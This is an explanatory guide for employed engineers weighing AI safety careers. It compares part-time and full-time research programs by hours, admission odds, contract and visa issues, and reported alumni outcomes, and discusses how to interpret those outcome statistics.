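# Trying AI safety work through part-time and short research programs before leaving a job

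## The advice, and which programs fit around a job

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is technical. The career guide *AI safety technical research* from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, divides technical work into empirical and theoretical research. Empirical research involves a lot of programming and experiments on current models, while theoretical research is closer to mathematics. The field also has jobs in policy, communications and operations.

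An engineer thinking of moving into AI safety can resign and look for a way in full-time, or stay employed and try the work in the evenings first. Career advisers mostly recommend trying it first. The trial should reveal something about fit, which has three parts: interest (wanting to do the work), ability (doing it well), and employability (finding someone who will pay for it).

Enjoying the research, being good at it and getting hired to do it don't always go together. An engineer can enjoy every evening spent on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and still produce mediocre research. Someone who does good research may still not find a job, partly for reasons unrelated to them. 80,000 Hours attributes the difficulty of getting these jobs to a shortage of managers.

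### The ladder of cheap tests

Advisers call their method a "ladder of cheap tests". Each test is a short, bounded trial of a kind of work that takes little time or money and could change a decision. The first tests take a weekend or a few evenings, such as taking a free course, writing a blog post about a think tank's report, or building a small data tool that somebody might use. These quickly show whether a person finds the work miserable, and someone who enjoys it moves on to something longer, ideally with supervision. The same advisers suggest applying for a few jobs early on, even with doubtful chances. This makes sense because a job application with a work test measures employability more directly than any side project can.

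80,000 Hours gives similar advice in its guide, which names two ways to predict fit: try the work, and talk to people who know it. Trying the work starts with Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, then moves to deep learning and safety itself. But 80,000 Hours also says that for many people the best trial is a job as a machine learning engineer outside safety. This conflicts somewhat with the ladder, because taking a new job is a large commitment, except for engineers who already build machine learning systems and have in effect been running this trial for years. 80,000 Hours also tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some empirical research roles now, even without a machine learning background, so the ladder may delay them unnecessarily.

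The guide also cautions that enjoyment can come after expertise, so a person who is bored in week two may just not know enough yet to enjoy the work.

The case for trying before resigning rests on four premises:

1. Reflection alone cannot settle fit.
2. A small project can tell a person much about it.
3. Leaving a job costs far more than a project does.
4. Waiting a few months costs little.

The argument depends on all four premises. If small projects are uninformative, the engineer gives up three months of evenings without learning anything that helps them decide. If waiting means losing a lot, because the field moves fast or others do the useful work first, even a trial that takes few hours has a serious downside. A test is worth doing when the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the loss from a wrong decision, is greater than what the engineer gives up to do the test. Someone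 who will resign regardless of the result gains nothing from the test except perhaps a skill. The following sections check each premise against the evidence.

### Programs that fit around a job

A part-time program is a mentored or team project that people do on evenings and weekends, usually remotely and without pay. The smallest commitment is a Sprint, a weekend research hackathon run by the nonprofit Apart Research and open to anyone. According to Apart Research's *About*, it has run more than 50 Sprints, with over 8,700 participants and over 1,700 submitted projects. That is about five participants per submission, which could be due to team size, people who submit nothing, or both. A recent Sprint, on "swarm alignment", ran from Friday 6 to Sunday 8 November 2026, so an engineer with an ordinary working week would miss at most one day of work.

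AI Safety Camp is a much larger commitment. It is an online program of about three months in which teams work on projects fixed in advance. Its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. Participants promise at least ten hours a week and can join only one team, because people who were allowed to join several usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. Each project's lead reviews the applications and picks the team. Leads need a project idea and "some research experience", so they may have only a little more experience than their team members.

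The project largely determines what an engineer would be testing. The eleventh camp offered work on probes (simple classifiers that check a model's internals for worrying behaviour) and on whether AI agents collude in market games. It also offered a simulation of markets in permits for large training runs, a YouTube channel of short videos, and organising for a protest group. Three months of video editing will not show whether somebody can do research, though it may still be time well spent.

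AI Safety Camp pays little, and the money isn't guaranteed. In one funding appeal, it set stipends at $1,000 per team member and $1,500 per lead, only for people who said the money would help their work, and only if donors gave enough. Leads had priority, followed by members in low-income countries and then everyone else, so an employed engineer who joined a team from a rich country would be in the last group. For the twelfth edition, the organisers budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Applications to join a team closed on 29 November 2026, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list of programs and their deadlines.

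SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a three-month remote program that pairs each participant with a mentor, an experienced researcher who sets or supervises the project. The spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May, with more than 130 projects in safety, governance, security and biosecurity. Its mentors came from Google DeepMind, RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. Participants choose how much time to commit, typically between 5 and 20 hours a week, which makes SPAR the most adjustable of the longer programs for someone with a demanding job. The program ends with a Demo Day that safety organisations attend, and some projects continue afterwards. Participants do not need prior research experience, although individual mentors may want particular skills. If SPAR follows last winter's calendar, applications for spring 2027 will close in mid-January.

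Ruben Castaing and Nelson Gardner-Challis, with colleagues in Australia, built the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) for people who cannot put a career on hold or leave a family for months. The first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025, from 9:30 to 5:00, and participants studied for an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes a week between sessions. TARA is more like a course than like the other programs here. Participants spent the first eleven weeks on material from ARENA, a full-time bootcamp for engineers moving into safety research, and the last three on a project of their own. Everyone paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and finished a project.

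Nineteen of the 21 participants finished. On average, those 19 put their chance of getting through the ARENA material alone at 42%, which suggests that meeting in a fixed place on a fixed day helped, though these are self-estimates from people who had just succeeded. The format matters to people who look after children in the evenings, because it takes one full day of the weekend and comparatively little other time. The organisers were still looking for money for another cohort when they reported these results.

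### Programs that replace the job

A full-time cohort program pays participants to do research for two or three months, usually in person. The hours alone make it impossible to keep working a normal job, and the three best-known British programs also expect participants to work from an office in London or Cambridge. An engineer who is accepted has to take leave or resign.

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts people into teams of three or four to write an academic paper under a supervisor. The winter 2027 program lasts 13 weeks, from 11 January to 9 April, and pays £15,000 and covers food, office space and flights. In the first week, participants study and rank a handful of projects, and the staff then form the teams. Past participants include undergraduates and engineers with ten years at Google. Applicants go through a skills assessment and an interview. The following cohort runs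 from June to September 2027.

Pivotal is shorter and more individual. Each fellow works on their own project, meets weekly with an outside mentor, and joins a cohort of about 25. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) describes the program as full-time. The nine-week round of summer 2026 paid £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, with travel, weekday meals and £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London. Strong projects can win up to six more months of funding, but an employer who has agreed to nine weeks of leave may not agree to a much longer absence.

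ERA, in Cambridge, is also full-time and in person. Its winter 2027 fellowship runs for ten weeks, from 18 January to 26 March, and applications closed in September. ERA pays fellows £10,000, covers travel costs, and provides visa support and meals during working hours. It also promises lodging on its website, but not in the winter announcement. Ten weeks of rent in Cambridge would cost enough that lodging is worth asking about before accepting a place.

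Some programs make exceptions for very senior people, but most engineers shouldn't plan around them. GovAI, a governance research institute, runs a comparable full-time fellowship in London and offers to discuss accommodations with exceptional senior candidates (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*). Anthropic's new residency for staff-level engineers and professors sometimes allows remote work.

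The timing is awkward for people with long notice periods. LASR closed applications on 20 September, sent offers in November and starts on 11 January. That leaves six to ten weeks between offer and first day, while three months' notice is common for senior staff in Britain. But an engineer can apply to every program here while employed and decide whether to leave only after getting an offer. Pivotal Research estimates that its main form takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

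### How many hours each one takes

The totals below are weeks multiplied by weekly hours. A three-month program is assumed to last 13 weeks, a full-time week 40 hours, and a hackathon two long days.

| Program | Length | Hours a week | Total hours | Possible alongside a normal job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart hackathon | one weekend | about 20 | about 20 | yes |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5 to 20 | about 65 to 260 | yes |
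| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | 10 or more | about 130 | yes |
| TARA | 14 weeks | about 11 | about 150 | yes |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | 40 | about 360 | no |
| ERA | 10 weeks | 40 | about 400 | no |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | 40 | about 520 | no |

An engineer working ten hours a week in the evenings would need a year to put in as many hours as a LASR participant does in one winter. SPAR allows up to 20 hours a week, but adding that to a 40-hour job makes a 60-hour week for three months. For most people with a family, a realistic total over those three months is 65 to 130 hours.

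80,000 Hours quotes a rough hiring test for research engineers from Google DeepMind's safety team, which would probably want to interview someone who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in "a few hundred hours". AI coding tools have surely cut the hours needed since the team wrote that. Taken at face value, though, a few hundred hours is more than the camp takes, and only the most time-intensive version of SPAR comes close. A part-time program can therefore give an early indication of ability, but it isn't equivalent to that test.

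### Getting in

The programs that require the fewest hours are generally the easiest to get into. Apart's hackathons accept everyone. TARA took 21 of 46 applicants, without interviews. Pivotal accepts around 3%, after a form, a short video interview, a work task set by the mentor and a personal interview. cleverhack cites an estimate from a May 2026 guide on the forum LessWrong that selective full-time programs take 3 to 10% of applicants and part-time remote ones about 20%. That estimate is second-hand, but it is consistent with the programs' published numbers.

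SPAR is the most open about its odds. People can apply to several projects in a round, and each mentor decides separately. In *Advice for applying*, SPAR gives the share of applicants who got into any project at all in fall 2025:

- 13% of those who applied to one or two projects
- 20% of those who applied to three to five
- 33% of those who applied to six to ten

SPAR therefore recommends sending many applications. The advice is probably right, but the figures exaggerate the benefit if stronger or more determined applicants also send more applications. If each application had the same independent chance of success, and applicants sent the middle number in their band, that chance would be about 9% in the lowest band and about 5% in the other two. Extra applications seem to help, but each helps less than the first. This may be because people apply to their best match first, or because mentors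 tend to agree about whom to turn down.

Which projects someone applies to matters at least as much as how many. The most popular project that season drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Mentors often want one specific skill, so an engineer who knows PyTorch (a common machine learning library) or has fine-tuned models does better to look for projects that ask for those skills than to choose projects for a famous name. A rejection from SPAR is also weak evidence about ability, because a mentor with one opening may just have wanted an economist.

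### What to check before applying

Before joining a program, an employee should read the clauses in their employment contract on outside work and intellectual property. Some employers require permission for any second activity, occasionally even an unpaid one. The intellectual property clause may give the employer ownership of whatever the employee invents or writes, including work done at home in their own time.

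The scope of such a clause depends on local law. California's Labor Code, for example, protects inventions that employees make in their own time with their own equipment, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business or planned research. A study of deception in language models is probably protected if the engineer who does it works at a bank, but probably not if they work at a company that trains language models. Engineers at those companies are also among the most likely to be considering AI safety work.

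This matters because the programs push people to publish. LASR teams submit a paper, and Pivotal fellows usually write a paper or a policy brief. Pivotal lets its fellows keep ownership of their research, but it can only give up its own claim, not an employer's. Unpaid leave does not remove the problem either, because a person on leave is still an employee and their contract normally still applies. Before starting the work, it is sensible to get the employer's written permission, which should name the project.

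The subject of an AI Safety Camp project can cause trouble at work. One team in the eleventh camp set out to write critiques of AI firms for skipping over safety failures. Another recruited organisers for Stop AI, a group that demands a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence. An employee of an AI firm would want to choose a team carefully.

Visas can be a harder limit than contracts. The American H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers hold, permits work only for the sponsoring employer. Pay from anyone else needs separate authorisation, so it is worth asking an immigration lawyer about even a $1,000 camp stipend. A holder who resigns to try AI safety work generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

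Joining a full-time program in Britain can require a visa. LASR helps participants without the right to work there get one through the Government Authorised Exchange, a route for temporary workers. GovAI sponsors three-month work visas and tells successful applicants that they must stay for some time in the country where they apply for the visa. Before handing in notice, an engineer who needs a visa should ask the program how long it usually takes, because the notice period and the visa wait both have to fit into the few weeks between the offer and a fixed start date.

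## What a short project shows about fit

### Interest

A short project tests interest better than it tests ability or employability. Much of the evidence for this comes from AI Safety Camp. Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher, interviewed some of its participants and mentors in early 2022 and reported his findings in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). He found that the camp was full of people who had already spent one to three years considering AI safety, yet some of them decided after about a hundred hours of project work that the research wasn't for them. This supports the premise that reflection alone cannot settle fit.

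More often, participants came away more convinced that they could contribute. Steiner points out that people who join the camp are usually getting more involved in the field anyway, so it is hard to say how much of this the camp caused.

Before the interviews, Steiner estimated that 35% of the camp's value came from signalling (showing employers what one can do), 25% from the research itself and 15% from learning. Afterwards, he estimated that 35% came from testing fit, 30% from signalling and 15% from research, with the rest spread over other things. He based these percentages on his own impressions rather than calculating them from participants' answers. The camp's coordinator commented that they matched the first five camps. Steiner also wondered whether "testing fit" was too neat a label, because some participants may just have wanted an easier way into a field they had already chosen,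 in which case the camp did little to test their fit.

A weekend project shows less about fit than a longer one. In June 2026 Apart Research ran a 48-hour hackathon with 17 in-person sites. Gelves organised the Bogotá site and describes it in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026). On the Friday 33 people came, most of them new to AI safety research, and 25 submitted a report. Of the 16 who answered the main survey afterwards, 15 said they were significantly more interested in AI safety, and 14 said they were now trying to move into the field.

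The survey shows that a weekend of research can leave newcomers keen to do more, but not how many people the weekend changed. Seventeen of the 33 didn't answer, so the share trying to move into the field could be anywhere from 42% to 94%. When Gelves chose about 60 of the 179 applicants, he also favoured those who had already engaged with AI safety, and some of them were probably trying to move before they arrived. He advises taking the figure "with a pinch of salt".

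AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* reports that many participants at the same event arrived with an "industry MVP mindset". They expected to ship a product, and mentors had to redirect them towards a research question. A software engineer who still wants to build the product at the end of the weekend has learned that they may be less interested in research.

Three months of evenings show whether interest lasts after the novelty fades and experiments start failing. But short projects with a fixed end date favour tidy, engineering-like work, as Steiner notes, and open-ended research can feel quite different. MATS, a competitive 12-week research fellowship, suggests in *Applying to MATS* (2026) that people who mainly want tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers may want to reconsider applying. Someone could enjoy a well-planned camp project and then dislike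 a job in which half the ideas fail. A full-time cohort is a better test of fit for open-ended research, because participants do the work all day and have time to abandon a first idea.

### Ability

Teams at the Bogotá site won two of the hackathon's six prizes and two honourable mentions, out of 216 submissions worldwide. Newcomers can evidently produce work in a weekend that judges like, but expert judgement of research is often unreliable, which limits what the prizes show about the newcomers. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers was only 0.2. With agreement that low, only half of the variation in the average of four reviewers' scores reflects the proposals. Machine learning reports may be easier to judge, but one judge's opinion of one report is still weak evidence.

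Some of the most detailed data on judging ability in AI safety comes from MATS, which made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (May 2026), an unsigned analysis of its selection data, compares fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. Application features, including a coding test, education and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' scores, together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. The coding test predicted who got in, but its correlation with mentors' ratings was close to zero (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

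These figures understate how well applications predict performance, because mentors rated only the people whom MATS had admitted. Applicants who would have struggled most were mostly rejected, so they are missing from the data. Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard formula gives its size:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between scores and performance among all applicants, r′ is the same correlation among those admitted, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If r is 0.5, the score explains 25% of the variation in performance. If admission halves the spread of scores, the correlation falls to about 0.28, and the score explains only 8%.

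Admission distorts the coding result in another way. Applicants with poor coding scores get in only if something else about them is impressive, so the weaker coders among those admitted tend to have other strengths. This can hide a real benefit of coding skill.

Chance also creates an error in the opposite direction by making the features look more predictive than they are. With 57 people and three to five features, random numbers would explain about 5 to 9% of the variation, so the 8% in the first cohort could be chance. In the later cohorts, which had more features, chance would explain more than 10%. The ratings are also a blunt measure, because a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation in mentors' scores on four separate qualities.

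MATS fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers grade it. The grades correlated weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts) and almost not at all with whether fellows later published. Range restriction affects these numbers as well, and the last cohort had had only about six months to publish. Still, the reception of one write-up is weak evidence of an engineer's ability.

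For a MATS report, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Teichman presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. If three months of full-time work often isn't enough, 130 hours of evening work won't be either. A part-time project can show whether someone can finish a piece of research and has adequate technical skills, but it gives little evidence of whether they can choose good problems.

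The premise that a small project can tell a person much about fit therefore holds fairly well for interest and only partly for ability.

### Employability

According to Teichman's interviews, organisations hire mainly on recommendations from people they trust. A reference from someone who has worked directly with the candidate and knows what good work looks like in the field counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Generic academic references count for little, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its fellowship produces the kind of reference that counts, but its selection data are broadly consistent with it.

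MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants which kinds of AI safety involvement they already had, such as courses or research programs. The number of kinds an applicant reported barely predicted whether any mentor wanted them. In a random pair of one wanted and one unwanted applicant, the wanted one had the higher count 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

References predicted mentors' choices better. Mentors wanted 19.6% of applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one, the largest gap for any type of reference. Part of this gap must come from other differences between the two groups. In an earlier cohort, mentors also rated fellows with such a reference slightly higher (7.65 against 7.31), but knowing about the reference did not improve on predictions from reviewers' scores alone.

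For an engineer with limited evenings, one project with an attentive mentor is probably worth more than three programs on a CV. A three-month part-time project can produce a reference if the mentor sees enough of the work, but a weekend rarely does. A weekend can still lead to something longer, as it did for one of the Mexican teams, which Apart picked for its fellowship. At AI Safety Camp, Steiner found that most mentors put in few hours and left the decisions to the team. The camp has since changed its format, but it is still worth asking a mentor or project lead how often they meet participants and whether they write references.

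A full-time cohort shows more about fit because it often ends with a decision about the participant, and an offer of paid time is better evidence of employability than praise. For example, MATS fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 75% continue. Selection is based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work.

### Three results that are easy to misread

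An engineer who joins a team, runs experiments well on a mentor's idea and gets their name on the paper may look better suited to research than they are, depending on the job they want. Teichman found that many organisations currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. The paper is good evidence that the engineer suits that work, but weak evidence that they suit a job that involves setting the agenda. The same organisations also expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people for technical execution, as AI takes over more of it, and will care more about research judgement.

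A participant can test their own judgement during the project by writing down, before each meeting with the mentor, what they think the team should do next and why, then comparing it with what the mentor suggests. After ten meetings they will have a better idea of whether they could have run the project themselves. The mentor won't always be right, but if the participant never sees the obvious next experiment, that is some evidence that they couldn't have.

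A weak result from working ten hours a week while tired may be a false negative. Plenty of people who would do well full-time will produce little after a day's work and putting a child to bed. Suppose that under those conditions 60% of well-suited people get a weak result, as do 80% of poorly suited people. Someone who began with a 50% chance of being well suited should then lower that estimate only to 43% after a weak result, but raise it to 67% after a strong one. Under these assumptions, a strong result is more informative than a weak one.

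Before giving up, it makes sense to take a week of holiday and work on the same project during the day. If progress per hour improves a lot, tiredness was probably the problem. If the engineer has a free week, a clear task and a mentor who answers questions, and still makes little progress, that is stronger evidence of a poor fit.

A mentor may reject an applicant for lacking a skill that matters less to other mentors. In the unsigned MATS analysis, maths was the strongest predictor of whom interpretability mentors wanted, and software engineering hardly mattered. Among mentors working on the control and oversight of AI systems, software engineering mattered more than maths. A strong software engineer could easily be rejected by interpretability mentors and accepted by those working on control and oversight.

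Individual mentors also disagreed with MATS's central score. Across 25 mentors or mentoring teams, the correlation between their rankings and that score ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, but many ranked only five to ten people, so much of this variation is noise. Mentors wanted 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Those who reapply are probably the more promising ones, but a first rejection clearly doesn't rule people out. Several rejections from mentors who wanted exactly the engineer's skills are much more informative than one first rejection.

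### Other ways to find out

Applying for jobs directly can be quick. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, one applicant estimated that the first stage of that fellowship's application took one to three hours. The second stage required tests, references and essays in about a week, which is hard to fit around a job. First-stage rejections usually come without reasons, so applicants can't tell whether the problem was their ability, their CV or the competition.

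A work test is more informative because the applicant does a sample of the job, and some employers pay for the longer ones. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly used a five-hour engineering test to choose MATS fellows. Among the 87 people who completed it, test results had almost no correlation with MATS's own application scores (0.05). Those 87 had already passed several rounds, so range restriction applies here too, but the result suggests that someone with an unimpressive application may still do well on a work test. Some organisations told Teichman that they would like four-week work trials, purely to assess candidates. An employee could do one on annual leave or a short unpaid break, and would learn more about that employer's standards than from three months of evening work elsewhere.

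Reproducing a published paper used to be a standard self-test. Google DeepMind's "few hundred hours" is one version, and 80,000 Hours also quotes a hiring manager at Anthropic who would immediately interview anyone able to write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library in a few weeks. Now that AI agents can do much of this work, finishing the task proves less about the engineer. Engineers can still test whether they notice when the agent makes a mistake. Teichman's interviewees say that experienced engineers spot badly designed AI-written code, while junior ones often accept it. An engineer who reproduces a paper today should therefore be able to explain every discrepancy from the published results without asking the agent.

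A salaried machine learning job is the slowest of these tests, but it pays. A year in one shows far more about engineering ability than any evening project. It can also lead to work that no short program can replicate, because AI companies give many of the roles that put safety measures into production to engineers they already employ. The job doesn't test whether someone likes safety research or can choose good research questions, so it suits people who mainly doubt their technical ability.

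### What to write down before starting

After a project, it is easy to blame a weak result on tiredness or to read too much into a kind word from a mentor. Deciding in advance what each result would mean makes this harder. One page is enough:

- **The decision and its date.** For example, whether to apply in September for a full-time cohort that starts in January.
- **What happens without the project.** Someone who would apply anyway should apply now.
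- **Interest.** How many planned sessions they can skip, for reasons other than work or family, before they count it as a bad sign. A one-line note after each session helps, because people remember the last week better than the first ten.
- **Ability.** One result that is realistic in the hours available, and the name of the person who will judge it. The best judge is someone who has supervised other newcomers and can compare.
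- **Employability.** The question for the mentor at the end, which should be specific: "Would you recommend me for a job, and which one?" A vague answer is probably a no.
- **What would void the test.** If a child is ill for a month or the mentor disappears, the project has shown very little, and the sensible response is to run it again.

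## What became of participants

A project can show engineers that they like research and do it reasonably well, but they will also want to know whether earlier participants went on to work in AI safety. Most programs publish some outcomes, usually as a percentage or a list of employers. The numbers are often impressive but easy to misread.

The share of a program's alumni who work in AI safety doesn't measure how many careers the program changed. Suppose a program admits 20 people, and the 18 who were about to get AI safety jobs anyway have them a year later. The program can truthfully report that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety, but this is a selection effect, caused by whom it admitted. Its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is zero. If another program admitted 100 beginners who would never have entered the field alone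 and got ten of them into it, it would report only 10% despite changing ten careers.

Surveys add a selection effect of their own, since people with good news are more likely to reply.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) examined how 17 programs, including SPAR, AI Safety Camp, Apart, LASR and ERA, measure their results. She is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. None of the programs had published data on a comparison group, such as the later careers of rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

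### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, came out in January 2024. Both of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. Sam Holton led the work independently of them, though they and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before it was published.

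Arb looked up 101 people from camps 4 to 6, all of which ran online. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Holton then removed the people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have published without the camp. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction.

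Arb Research also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 replied. Four of them (16.7%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, while eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. People with strong feelings are more likely to reply, so Arb also calculated a very cautious rate of 1.6% (4 of 249), which assumes the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply.

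The estimates therefore ranged from 1.6% to 20.8%. Holton judged 7.9% the most reasonable and was 70% confident that the true figure was between 5 and 10%. That range is too narrow, because chance alone gives a 70% range of about 5 to 11% for eight people out of 101, and possible mistakes about which people the camp had changed add further uncertainty.

Such mistakes are likely without a comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, as Arb acknowledges, and some would have published within a few years anyway. If 15 of 101 similar people who never attended had also published for the first time, the camp would account for about six of the 21, though nobody knows the real number. Excluding experienced researchers helps, but beginners can also enter a field without help.

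The count of eight could also be too low. An engineer who joins a safety team to build tools may never publish anything, and Arb's filter excluded AI researchers whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety. One participant left a software job at Google and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, although Arb thinks the camp probably played a smaller part in that move.

All this describes a smaller camp with a different format, and no newer assessment measures the same outcomes. In an appeal for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp reported $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp, up from roughly $600,000 in Arb's report. In another appeal, the camp credited alumni with 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organisations. If 43 different people held those jobs, they would equal 17% of the 249 people Arb surveyed, but the camp has run more editions since, so the true share is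 probably lower. The camp's list of positions includes one at OpenAI, which the organisers consider harmful on balance. In its 2026 fundraiser, AI Safety Camp cites its track record but no new assessment.

### What the other programs report

The highest figure comes from LASR Labs, which says 90% of alumni from previous cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It does not say how many people that is, how soon they found the work or whether they are still doing it. Thomas-Walters found the figure only in recruitment posts. The figure may well be right, but many of those LASR admits would probably have found such work before long even without the program, because LASR recommends itself to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year and then picks the strongest of them.

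By November 2025, Apart Research had recorded 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, but its success rate depends almost entirely on which participants one counts.

| Group | Size | 30 placements as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathon participants | over 5,000 | under 0.6% |
| Hackathon reports | 485 | 6% |
| Fellows | 105 | 29% |

For an engineer who signs up for a weekend hackathon, the first row is the relevant one, and the last applies only if Apart selects them to continue. The 29% may be too high even for fellows, because some of the 30 may never have held a fellowship. But Apart says it kept limited data on people at local hackathon sites, so it probably missed some placements.

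Apart calls it "a feature" that most people leave after a hackathon or after the Studio, its four-to-six-week second stage. It also says it lacks the money to support all its qualified applicants, so an engineer it doesn't pick after a hackathon learns little about their own ability from the rejection.

SPAR publishes no placement rate. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs it, identified about 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programs. An AI agent searched for them, and staff checked each one by hand. The 80 include people from Kairos's student-group program as well as SPAR, and Kairos does not say how many participants it searched among. Kairos reports that SPAR's fall 2025 round alone had 309 participants. Even if all 80 had come from that round, they would be 26% of it, so the share across every round and program must be much smaller.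 Kairos believes it caused a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the people had dealt with no other AI safety program.

Pivotal has 129 alumni from seven cohorts. It names about a dozen places where they went, including the UK's AI Security Institute and DeepMind, but doesn't give a placement rate. It also publishes satisfaction scores (8.8 out of 10 for quality) and sensibly warns that such scores are easy to game and differ from research impact.

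ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of more than 200 fellows by name and employer. ERA chose them as examples, so the 13% they represent is not a placement rate. The list is also slightly out of date, since it lists one fellow at GovAI while her profile on the same page lists her at Microsoft.

TARA is small, but its organisers are unusually open about its results, which are the most relevant here for someone who wants to keep their job. Soon after the program's 14 Saturdays of work, three of the 21 people who started had found part-time AI safety roles, and a fourth had accepted a place on a research program. The organisers credit the three roles to the participants' projects. In total, 19% had some kind of next step, though nobody had yet reported a full-time job.

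Earlier cohorts also faced less competition than people applying now. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Unless the number of jobs grows as quickly, new participants will probably have lower placement rates than earlier ones.

### From one program to another

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, the largest public analysis of what participants did next, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Apart's. Of these people, 72 (11.1%) went on to do another fellowship. The share was 20.2% at ERA (17 of 84) and 6.9% at MATS (15 of 218).

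One in five fellows in the data went on to another temporary program, possibly after a gap. The profiles don't show whether the first fellowship helped them get the second or whether they did another because no job followed. Clay thinks the pattern looks somewhat inefficient. A student may be happy to do two fellowships in a row, as undergraduates do several internships, but the chance of needing a second program matters more to an engineer who resigns for ERA's ten weeks.

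Clay also counted 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS and nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, in either direction. So part-time work sometimes leads to a selective full-time fellowship, but these moves involve at most 6% and 4% of the MATS profiles, respectively, and SPAR takes in hundreds of people a round. The real numbers are probably higher, because the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni by Clay's estimate, and fellows often leave less competitive programs off their LinkedIn pages.

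He also roughly estimated that 80% of the alumni still work in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement about what counted, and calls it directional. People who have left the field may have removed the fellowship from their profiles. If the profiles cover a third of alumni, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 27% to 93%, although neither extreme is plausible.

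Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, has said he would bet that SPAR participants have a "significantly lower" average research impact than MATS fellows, though he acknowledged plenty of confounders. Kidd has an obvious interest in that comparison, but he is probably right, because SPAR is less selective and involves fewer hours. At the time, it was accepting about 300 people a round, some three times as many as MATS. A lower average wouldn't mean that the same engineer would achieve much less by choosing SPAR. Kidd also suggested a study that would follow people from several programs over time, which could help to answer that question, but nobody appears to have published one.

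### Would they have got there anyway?

Programs that try to measure their counterfactual effect mostly ask their alumni. Kidd cites a survey in which 78% of MATS respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. An answer of "possibly" is weak evidence that the program made the difference. MATS also warns, in discussing a later survey, that successful alumni are more likely to respond and that alumni's views on the program's influence are subjective.

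Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this determined would probably have entered the field without the program. The figure gives her argument some support, but someone willing to work unpaid may still need the mentor the program provides.

Kidd replies that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Saving time is a counterfactual effect, but a placement rate doesn't measure it, because someone who would have found the same job a year later without MATS still counts as one placement.

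Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to better measure whether programs change participants' careers, called a regression discontinuity design. It compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it, since the two groups usually differ little. If those just above the cutoff are much more likely to work full-time in AI safety 18 months later, the program probably caused the difference. The comparison doesn't require a survey, because LinkedIn shows where most people work.

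Small cohorts make it hard for any one program to measure its effect by comparing admitted applicants with near-misses. LASR admits 12 to 16 people at a time. If nine of 15 admitted applicants and six of 15 near-misses found safety jobs, the gap could easily be chance, so Thomas-Walters wants programs to pool their data. Near-misses also apply to other programs. If half of LASR's near-misses went on to Pivotal or ERA, the study would partly compare LASR with its competitors, and a small gap would not mean that such programs are useless.

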